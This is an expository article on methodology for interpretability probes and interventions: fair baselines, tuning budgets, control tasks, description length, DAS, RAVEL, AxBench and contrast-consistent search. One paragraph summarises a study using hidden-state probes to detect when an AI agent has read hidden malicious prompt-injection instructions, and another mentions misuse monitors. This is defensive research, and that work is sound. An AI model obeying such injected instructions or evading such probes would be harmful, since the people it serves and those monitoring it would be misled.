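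Any differentiable loss can train an additive vector, the w in h + αw, where α is the steering factor. Wu and colleagues show that the gradient for w is α times the gradient for the activation. One step of plain gradient descent therefore shifts the activation in proportion to α², so a learning rate that works for one steering factor may be far too high for another. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains one vector per layer as such a baseline, and also trains LoRA adapters and the full network on the same four models. An additive vector is the same for every input, so if the new method's edit depends on the activation, the comparison tests that dependence as well as nonlinearity. A linear edit that also depends on the activation, such as LoReFT's, would be a closer match.

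The usual linear method for reading out tokens is the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It maps an activation h to Ah + b, then applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between these probabilities and the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

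Belrose and colleagues also compared this with training a new output matrix for each layer. The new matrix is more flexible, but it needed considerably more training and often ended with worse predictions. With 4,096-entry activations and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, it has about a billion weights, compared with 17 million for A. Two linear baselines can therefore perform differently because one is harder to fit.

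Refitting the baseline on the new method's data also matters. *LatentLens* (2026), which interprets the activations that represent images in vision-language models, trained new tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens instead of reusing a lens trained on text. Compared with applying the model's output matrix directly, the new lenses raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points on one model pair and lowered it on the other three. *LatentLens* did much better than both, and because the tuned lenses were retrained, a lack of training on image tokens can't explain their weaker results.

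Among all linear maps that compress centred activations to k numbers and then reconstruct them, projection onto the first k principal components has the smallest squared error. Principal component analysis matches only the reconstruction part of a sparse autoencoder's objective, since it has no sparsity penalty.

### The new architecture on the old objective

The other missing control is the new architecture trained with the standard objective. Without it, a researcher who sees the linear baseline do badly could credit the new objective and architecture jointly when the architecture alone was enough to explain the improvement.

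Many papers compare architectures under cross-entropy. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) fits probes to detect when an AI agent has read text containing hidden malicious instructions. Averaged over four layers, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on held-out data, and the multi-layer networks scored lower. The paper concludes that nonlinear capacity doesn't help in this setting. But every probe used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training passes, and the larger networks might have done better with different settings.

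### Equal settings are not equal tuning

Comparing two probes at the same learning rate may be unfair, because the best rate for one may be poor for the other. Each probe's settings should be tuned equally thoroughly.

A comparison can also be unfair because one probe gets more hyperparameter search than the other, even when their training settings match. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained all its probes with the same loss and learning rate, but tried four widths for its multi-layer network, a choice its linear probes don't have. If equally good runs vary normally with standard deviation σ, the best of four runs scores about 1.03σ above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.25σ. Testing the winner on fresh data removes the part of this advantage that came from luck with the validation examples. The probes' inputs also need to match.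 The paper's simplest linear probe receives an average over layers, while the multi-layer network receives every layer separately, so the fair baseline is the paper's other linear probe, which also receives every layer.

Research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, has developed more careful protocols. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives every optimiser the same number of search trials, 50 or 100 depending on the dataset. The optimisers share most of the search grid, but each also has its own extra settings. The paper then retrains the best configuration with three seeds, reports the final score rather than the best score during training, and publishes the whole search budget. An equal number of trials still covers less of the search space for a method with more settings.

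A budget curve shows whether the winner depends on the number of trials. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shuffles the 23 configurations tried for each method 10,000 times and averages the best result after one trial, two trials and so on. For probes, there is also an exact formula. If the n validation scores in ascending order are v₁ to vₙ, the expected best of b randomly chosen trials is

Σᵢ vᵢ · C(i − 1, b − 1) / C(n, b)

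where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. With scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.90, the expected best of two is 0.87. If the new method leads only when both methods get a single trial, it is easier to tune but may be no better once tuned.

### When gains from new losses shrank

The best-known warning about comparing losses under unequal conditions comes from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined years of papers on new losses, many of which reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the 2006 contrastive loss.

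The newer methods often had other advantages. One widely cited paper used a stronger image network than its competitors. Others used larger embeddings or better image augmentation, and most papers tuned on the test set. Many also copied low baseline scores from an earlier implementation that used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets in each batch. That implementation also set the margin of the triplet loss, another old baseline, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

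Musgrave and colleagues used the same image network, embedding size, augmentation and batch size for all 14 methods. They tuned each method with 50 rounds of Bayesian search, with four-fold cross-validation in every round, then averaged the scores from ten final training runs. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best other method |
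|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 76.2 |

The old loss came first on one dataset and trailed by three or four points on the others. Those gaps are well outside the 95% intervals, so some newer losses helped, but by far less than the papers had reported. Musgrave and colleagues corrected many problems at once, so their results don't show how much of the original gains came from tuning.

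Their protocol also shows that the same settings don't suit every loss. A batch size of 32 worked for most of them, but FastAP did poorly on CUB200 at that size. With a batch size of 256, it performed about as well as the rest.

The same pattern also appears in language-model training. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-examined optimisers whose inventors had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard optimiser. With each optimiser carefully tuned, the best speedups were 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion.

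### Scaling and numerical noise

Activation entries can have very different variances, and Belrose and colleagues note that a few "rogue dimensions" often dominate. Researchers therefore often standardise activations before fitting a probe, replacing each entry hᵢ with zᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation in the training set. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this because uneven variances can make probes harder to fit at some layers than others, which makes comparisons across layers less reliable.

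Standardising also changes the effect of a weight penalty. On raw activations, an entry with ten times the standard deviation of another can have the same influence on the score with a tenth of the weight, so its squared penalty is a hundredth as large. If a method standardises its activations and its baseline doesn't, the same penalty setting affects the two differently.

You can apply a standardised probe to raw activations by dividing each weight by σᵢ and subtracting Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ from the constant. This leaves the scores unchanged but can change the direction a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the standardised weights are (1, 0.2). The raw weights are (0.1, 2), so the direction points almost entirely along the second entry, which barely varies. The variance along this direction is 0.26, compared with an average of 50 for random directions.

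Low variance along a probe's direction doesn't matter if the probe only reads activations. But if a researcher removes the direction to test whether the model relies on it, the edit may be too small to matter. Jiang therefore compares the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random ones, and disregards single-direction removals when the ratio is below three. For a pretrained Mamba model on a parity task, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the tiny effect of removing the direction can't show whether the model used it.

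Adding a vector v to the standardised activation adds σᵢvᵢ to entry i of the raw activation. Converting a steering vector or difference in means to raw coordinates therefore requires multiplying each entry by σᵢ, whereas converting probe weights requires dividing by σᵢ.

Rounding errors are a smaller concern. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three language models while varying the batch size and numerical precision used to compute activations. For probes at the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

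Probes on generated text were less stable, because rounding sometimes changed which word the model produced. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, although accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. Most of the changes occurred where the text itself had diverged. Khatri recommends reporting agreement on individual examples, since gains and losses can cancel in the overall accuracy. Fitting both probes to one saved set of activations avoids the problem. Khatri trained each probe only once, so it is unknown how these differences compare with variation across training seeds.

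### What the probe can learn by itself

A matched linear baseline usually has far fewer parameters than the probe it is compared with. For activations with 4,096 entries, a binary linear probe has 4,097 parameters, while a network with one hidden layer of 256 units has just over a million. With that many parameters, the larger probe may simply be learning the task from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn like this. In one of their tasks, a probe reads the activation for a word and chooses one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the matching control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They defined

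selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, on tagging and on the harder task of identifying which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The bilinear probe in the table is the linear probe's equivalent for pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
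| | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its advantage is poor evidence of nonlinear information. On dependencies, the multi-layer networks are clearly more accurate. Some of that lead remained when Hewitt and Liang chose settings that favoured selectivity (92.8% for two hidden layers against 91.0% for the bilinear probe), and they concluded that a bilinear probe cannot access some syntactic information. Smaller hidden layers and weight penalties could make the networks more selective, but the most popular safeguard, dropout, which randomly switches off units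 during training, mostly did not.

Control tasks need to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

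A selective probe can still rely on some other property that correlates with the labels, so the recent survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy can come only from the probe. Activations usually encode the identity of the current word, which makes labels assigned randomly to words easier to learn.

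### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. After each block, both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

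Suppose there are 100 yes/no labels. The first ten take ten bits to encode. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 for the next 30 and 0.9 for the last 60, those blocks take 15.4 and 9.1 bits, for a total of 34.6. A slower probe that stayed at 0.5 on the second block but reached 0.9 on the third would need 49.1 bits. Both probes are equally accurate at the end, but the first needed fewer examples to get there.

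Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
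| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Of ten probe designs at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real tags.

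The online code suits comparisons of architectures because it leaves the ordinary cross-entropy training unchanged, whereas the variational code replaces the loss. The online code is harder to use for comparing objectives because codelength is a sum of cross-entropies, which favours probes trained with cross-entropy. A probe trained with a pairwise loss also doesn't produce probabilities until its scores are calibrated.

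### The case for the best probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is never less than H(T | R), and the excess is the probe's error. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation contains about the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse, and there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

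They also object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although knowing a language involves a lot of it. They instead compare the representation with a simpler one. For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy H(T) is 3.61 bits. Their probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag with BERT, a language model that takes context into account, and 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits, and it beat fastText on tagging in just five of eleven languages.

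Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove an awkward consequence of the argument. If every sentence gets a unique set of activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about the language but not how the model represents it. They accept that simple probes can show how easily other parts of a network could extract information, and call for a rigorous measure of that ease. Description length is one candidate.

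*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to randomising the representation, and recommends using either control rather than cross-entropy alone.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies when the question is whether information is available at all. Someone checking whether activations leak a user's identity should use the strongest probe possible, because a linear probe's failure to find it would be falsely reassuring. So should someone building a misuse monitor, who needs good performance on new data and can ignore selectivity. Simple probes, control tasks and description length suit questions about how a model represents information, including whether a new probe architecture performs better because it uses information that a linear probe can't.

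When a comparison changes only the objective, both probes have the same number of parameters, so a difference in capacity can't explain the result. One loss may still encourage more memorisation than the other, and running the control task with both would test for that. Arora and colleagues extended the control task to interventions on a model's behaviour. When they accounted for performance on arbitrary outputs, distributed alignment search had a smaller lead over other ways of finding a direction.

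## One direction fitted by different objectives

A researcher can isolate the effect of the objective by requiring every method to produce a single direction in activation space. If the data, extraction site and tuning also match, any difference in results comes from how each method chose its direction. In the formulas below, x is an activation, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two classes (for example, true and false statements), x̄ is the overall mean and C is the within-class covariance matrix.

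| Method | Direction a | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Minimises −Σᵢ log σ(zᵢ(a·xᵢ + c)), where zᵢ is 1 for true and −1 for false | Labels |
| Difference in means | μ₁ − μ₀ | Labels |
| Linear discriminant analysis | C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | Labels |
| Principal components | Maximises Σᵢ (a·(xᵢ − x̄))² with a of length one | None |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Minimises −Σ log pₐ(yₛ) with a of length one | The network's output |

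For DAS, pₐ(yₛ) is the probability of the second input's answer after an interchange intervention along a. DAS with one direction is therefore a linear probe with an interventional objective.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches the direction found by discriminant analysis, which assumes those conditions, as the amount of data grows. A strong penalty on squared weights instead pulls logistic regression towards the difference in means. The penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the gradient of the loss lies along μ₁ − μ₀ if the classes are balanced.

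### Separating classes and moving between them

Suppose activations have two entries. Activations for false statements average (0, 0) and those for true statements average (1, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The inverse of the within-class covariance matrix C then has 2.78 on its diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere. Discriminant analysis multiplies this inverse by the difference in means, which gives (2.78, −2.22). This direction is proportional to (1, −0.8) and lies about 39 degrees from the difference in means.

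Discriminant analysis uses the second entry, which has the same average in both classes, to cancel out variation it shares with the first. Suppose sentence length, scaled to have variance 1, moves the activation along (0.8, 1), and the first entry also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. This produces exactly the covariance above. The direction (1, −0.8) is at right angles to (0.8, 1), so length has no effect on its score.

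| Direction | Vector | AUROC | Average false statement after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0.76 | (1, 0) |
| Discriminant analysis | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | (0.61, −0.49) |
| First principal component | (1, 0.86) | 0.66 | (0.58, 0.49) |

The AUROCs assume Gaussian classes of equal size. The last column shows the result of moving the average false statement's activation along each direction until its value along that direction matches the average true statement's. With the difference in means, the edited activation lands on the average true statement. The discriminant direction is the best classifier of the three, but editing along it moves the first entry only 61% of the way and also moves the second, which should not have changed.

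*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes this geometry for contrast pairs. Let x⁺ and x⁻ be the centred activations of a statement and its negation. A separating direction n gives them scores of opposite sign. A translating direction t takes one to the other, so that x⁺ = x⁻ + αt for some number α. In the ideal case, the differences x⁺ − x⁻ all lie along t, and the sums x⁺ + x⁻ lie in the plane that separates the classes, which is orthogonal to n.

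In the example, a pair with sentence length L has activations (0.5 + 0.8L, L) and (−0.5 + 0.8L, L). The difference is (1, 0) and the sum is 2L(0.8, 1), so t is (1, 0) and n is proportional to (1, −0.8). These directions would be the same if length moved the activation at right angles to truth. Schouten and Bloem tried to find n and t separately by looking for directions along which the sums vary unusually little or the differences vary unusually much. Both searches give the same directions in opposite order, so their method forces n and t to be equal.

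### Seven directions in CausalGym

The benchmark CausalGym is the cleanest early comparison of this kind. Arora and colleagues tested the five methods above, along with k-means clustering (which uses the difference between two cluster centres) and a random vector. Each method supplied one direction for the same interchange intervention. The 29 tasks cover English grammar, such as matching a verb to its subject. The models are from the Pythia family, which were all trained on the same data in the same order.

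The data were also well matched. Each task had 400 training examples, made by using each of 200 generated sentence pairs in both orders, so the methods that need no pairs still had access to both sentences. The researchers fitted a direction at every layer and at several positions in the sentence, then tested each one on 100 new examples.

Their score measures how far the intervention shifts the odds from the first sentence's continuation, y_b, to the second's, yₛ:

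log [pₐ(yₛ)/pₐ(y_b)] − log [p(yₛ)/p(y_b)]

Here p is the probability without the intervention. They took the best position at each layer and averaged over layers. They also measured selectivity by subtracting the score on a control task, which replaces the two correct continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". These are the averages over all tasks for the 6.9B model:

| Method | Log odds | Selectivity |
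|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Logistic regression | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random vector | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 3.42 means the odds are multiplied by about 31, and a score of 9.95 means they are multiplied by about 21,000. But DAS maximises log pₐ(yₛ), which is one of the terms in the score. None of the other methods uses the model's output, so we should expect DAS to score highest.

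The order reverses when the methods are compared by selectivity. DAS scored slightly higher than logistic regression on the 70M model (2.87 against 2.86) but lower on every larger one. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the model's outputs during training.

Selectivity isn't a neutral way to compare the methods either. The control task renames the two continuations but leaves the sentences in the same two classes, so logistic regression and difference in means find the same direction as before. Only DAS can adapt to the new words. The selectivity column therefore shows how much DAS can do when the model has no reason to connect the sentence to the output, not that logistic regression found a better direction. At the positions where DAS scored best on the real tasks, its control score must have averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47, which is more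 than its lead over logistic regression.

### How one direction can beat the whole activation

CausalGym's appendix also has results for swapping the entire activation. On the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the full swap averaged 1.40, compared with 3.94 for DAS. A simplified case shows how swapping one direction can have more effect than swapping the entire activation that contains it.

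Suppose the rest of the network computes r·x, and the two inputs' activations differ by d. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by r·d. Swapping only the value along a changes it by (a·d)(r·a). Among directions of length one, the largest change comes from the a that lies halfway between d and r, and it equals

(r·d + |r||d|)/2

This is never less than r·d, and it can be positive when r·d is zero. If d = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the inputs differ only in an entry that the network ignores, so a full swap doesn't change the output. With a = (0.71, 0.71), the intervention adds half of the difference in the first entry to the second entry, which changes the output by 0.5. DAS can find this direction because its objective rewards any change in the output, including one that the network would never produce by itself.

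Something similar may explain the results on tasks the model can't do. In one, the sentence begins with "No consultant" or "The consultant", and the model has to choose between "ever" and "never". The 14M model got 38% right, which is worse than guessing. The full swap and logistic regression both scored 0.10, but DAS scored 5.50. On a verb-agreement task that the same model got right 77% of the time, the scores were much closer: 3.28 for the full swap, 3.15 for logistic regression and 3.47 for DAS.

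When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they checked for this problem by applying the method to untrained networks with 16 input values and chance accuracy on the task. DAS produced the desired outputs no more often than chance when the hidden layer was small. It beat chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network has more accidental structure to search through. Arora and colleagues also found effects with DAS in an untrained 1B Pythia model. A strong DAS result is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism unless the same procedure fails on an untrained network or an arbitrary task.

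DAS may still be good at locating information. In two case studies on the trained 1B model, DAS and logistic regression identified largely the same positions as important at each layer, though the effects were larger with DAS.

### The penalty is part of the objective

The two-entry example suggests that difference in means should be better than logistic regression for interventions. In the main CausalGym results, logistic regression does better. The penalty on its weights explains the discrepancy, at least on the three small models used for tuning:

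| Log odds | 14M | 31M | 70M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.85 | 1.77 | 1.72 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 1.80 | 2.12 |
| Logistic regression, best squared penalty | 1.18 | 2.26 | 2.70 |

The logistic-regression scores come from a development set and the others from the test set, so small differences mean little. Without a penalty, logistic regression scored lower than difference in means on two models and about the same on the third. It came out ahead only after the researchers used intervention scores to choose its penalty, though they did not train it on those scores.

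With the heaviest penalty Arora and colleagues tried, logistic regression scored 1.05 on the 14M model and 1.90 on the 31M model, close to difference in means, as expected from the gradient argument. Intermediate penalties gave the best results. They left open why the squared penalty helps. The geometry partly explains it, since a penalty turns the separating direction towards the translating one.

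Tuning mattered for DAS too. On the 14M model, it scored 1.63 at the learning rate recommended in earlier work and 3.91 at a rate five times higher.

Discriminant analysis barely beat a random vector, even though it uses labels. From the 70M model upwards, activations have at least 512 entries, so 400 examples are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix. But the method also did badly on the two smaller models, whose activations have 128 and 256 entries, so sample size can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that the inverse covariance matrix C⁻¹ gives very large weight to directions along which activations barely vary. Edits along such directions may be too small to have much effect, as in Jiang's removal tests. The method's poor intervention score is therefore not evidence that it classifies badly.

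### From one direction to a subspace

Many concepts need more than one direction, so the number of directions is another choice that can confound the comparison. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared methods for finding the part of an activation that encodes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent. If a method has found the part that encodes the continent, replacing that part of the Paris activation with the same part from Tokyo should change the model's answer about the continent from "Europe" to "Asia", but should not change its answer about the language from "French" to "Japanese". They call the success rates on these two tests Cause and Iso (for isolation) and average them to get the final score.

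Three of the methods return a linear subspace. An adversarial linear probe is trained to find the subspace whose removal most hurts a classifier for the attribute. DAS maximises the intended change in the output, and multi-task DAS also penalises changes to other attributes. With Llama-2 7B, the three methods scored 48.8, 56.5 and 60.1 respectively on entities that did not appear in training.

This comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of the objective from the effect of subspace size, because Huang and colleagues picked the best size (32, 128, 512 or 2,048 dimensions) separately for each of the three methods and each attribute. The adversarial probe usually did best with 32 or 128 dimensions for attributes where a linear classifier was accurate, while DAS-based methods did better with larger sizes, such as 512 or 2,048, for most attributes. In the paper's plots, which cover subspaces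 from about 1% to 50% of the activation, larger subspaces generally had higher Cause and lower Iso scores. Isolating the objective would therefore require comparing the methods at each size.

*RAVEL* also contains a two-by-two comparison of objectives and architectures. Besides subspaces, it tests masks, which select individual entries of the activation to swap. Both came with and without the isolation loss:

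| Test set | Mask, change only | Mask, change and isolation | Subspace, change only | Subspace, change and isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entities | 52.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| New prompts | 49.8 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 65.6 |

The isolation loss helps in all four comparisons. Its main effect is 2.6 points on new entities and 6.2 on new prompts, while the main effect of using a subspace instead of a mask is 5.4 and 9.6 points. The isolation loss helps subspaces more than masks, by 2.1 points on new entities and 4.2 on new prompts, but each cell is a single test run, and the cells differ in the number of dimensions. The masks' objectives also differed in another way, because the best change-only mask used a penalty on its size and the multi-task mask generally worked better without one.

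The final score is the average of Iso and Cause, and the isolation loss trains directly on Iso. For city attributes, it raised Iso from 51.3 to 89.8 and lowered Cause from 73.0 to 57.1. Whether this is an improvement depends on the use, but the average weights the two scores equally.

The past tense of verbs is an extreme case. On new verbs, multi-task DAS scored 88.4 on Iso but 1.2 on Cause, so its edits usually left other attributes alone but almost never changed the past tense. Llama-2 answers about 95% of the test prompts correctly, so an edit that does nothing would score roughly 95 on Iso and at least 0 on Cause, for a combined average of about 48. The adversarial probe's combined score was 48.8, which is hardly better.

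*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) kept the objective the same and varied the features instead. Its masks select either entries of the activation or principal components, and are trained to minimise the same interventional cross-entropy as DAS. DAS's advantage over the masks therefore can't come from using interventions in training. The paper attributes it to DAS being the only method that learns the features with supervision, while the masks choose from a fixed set.

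That explanation is plausible, but the subspace sizes don't match here either. DAS had a fixed size for each variable, ranging from 16 dimensions to half the activation, while the masks could select any number of features without a penalty. The results also depend on how the layers are summarised. For the variable that stores the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions, DAS averaged 76% over the layers of Gemma-2 2B, against 63% for masks on entries and 64% for masks on principal components. The gap was smaller at each method's best layer, where DAS reached 88% and the masks 80% and 81%. For the answer letter, the mask on entries beat DAS at the best layer, 99% to 94%.

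*MIB* also shows why the choice of test pairs matters. The researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. On Llama-3.1 8B, DAS seemed to find it at the last token when the paired sums differed only in the carry. But in those pairs the carry determines the tens digit of the answer, so DAS could succeed by changing that digit. With randomly chosen pairs, DAS failed completely at that token. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the first result probably reflected the tens digit rather than the carry.

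### Detecting a concept and steering with it

AxBench, which supplied the steering scores in the comparison of RePS with other objectives, also has a detection task, so the same direction can be compared in both uses. To detect a concept, Wu and colleagues take the dot product of the direction with each token's activation and keep the highest value in the text.

Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. For steering, prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction with a loss designed for both tasks, was the only representation-based method competitive with them on steering, and it was also competitive on detection. Features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

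These rankings are consistent with the idea that an objective helps most on the task it resembles, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective, because ReFT-r1 also uses its own rule to set the intervention strength.

The two-entry example assumed ample data and correct labels. AxBench departs from both assumptions, which may also help explain why difference in means succeeds at detection. It provides only 144 training texts per concept. Its logistic-regression probe treats every token in a positive text as a positive example, even if only one phrase mentions the concept, whereas the test uses only the highest-scoring token. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and the model under study wrote the negative ones, so a direction could separate them partly by writing style. That shortcut is less useful on the test set because GPT-4o mini also wrote some of the negative test texts,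 which use a related word in a different sense.

### The same predictions with different explanations

The training objective can also affect results other than accuracy. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on frozen image-recognition networks and then applied attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a classification. They changed only the probe's loss, from cross-entropy over all classes to binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes/no question. The attributions became more concentrated on the object being classified, across several attribution methods and several ways of training the underlying network.

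The reason they propose is that ordinary cross-entropy does not fully determine the probe. It converts the class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class c the probability

exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so adding any one vector to the weights of every class does not affect the predictions or the loss. It does change the attributions from many methods, because they use the weights of a single class. Gairola and colleagues built two probes that differ only by such an added vector. On a test with a grid of images from different classes, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the correct image for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

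Binary cross-entropy removes the freedom to add the same constant to every class score without changing the loss. Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The softmax cross-entropy is 0.41, and it stays at 0.41 if all three scores rise by 3. The binary cross-entropy, summed over the classes, rises from 2.13 to 7.07 because the two wrong classes now get high probabilities.

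When a probe with several classes is trained with ordinary cross-entropy and no penalty, only the differences between the classes' weight vectors are meaningful. The weight vector for "French" by itself partly reflects the starting weights, because plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the vectors. Subtracting the weight vector for "German" gives a direction that doesn't depend on that sum. A binary probe with a single weight vector doesn't need this subtraction.

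The vision study tests an objective more fairly than scoring DAS by its interventions does, because neither of the study's losses contains a term for locating objects. If an objective leads only on the metric it optimises, the result may show little more than that the optimiser worked, so researchers have to test its advantage on a metric it was not trained for. With DAS, they could use the learned direction to classify new examples, or check whether the intervention disturbs unrelated answers. Multi-task DAS already trains on unrelated answers, so a better test for it would leave one attribute out of the isolation loss and measure how often the edit changes that attribute.

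## Contrast-consistent search: the training pairs or the loss?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a truth probe without labels. It introduced a new kind of training data and a new loss together, so its success could be due to either. Burns and colleagues designed it for cases where a language model's output may be false, for example because the model has learned to repeat a common human mistake.

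### How CCS works

1. Turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from every "No" activation. Call the results x⁺ and x⁻. This step removes the average effect of the last word, which would otherwise probably be the biggest difference between the two halves.
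4. Fit a linear probe p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ is the logistic function, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

   L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

5. Answer "Yes" if ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] is greater than 0.5.

The first term of the loss, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence term, rewards the probe for giving one of the two texts a probability near zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.09, for a total loss of 0.10. A probe that gives every text the same probability has a loss of at least 0.20, which it reaches when that probability is 0.4.

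The loss does not determine which answers are true, because a consistent probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues choose which of the probe's two outputs to count as "true" by taking the one that gives higher accuracy on the test set. This choice uses one bit of information from the labels.

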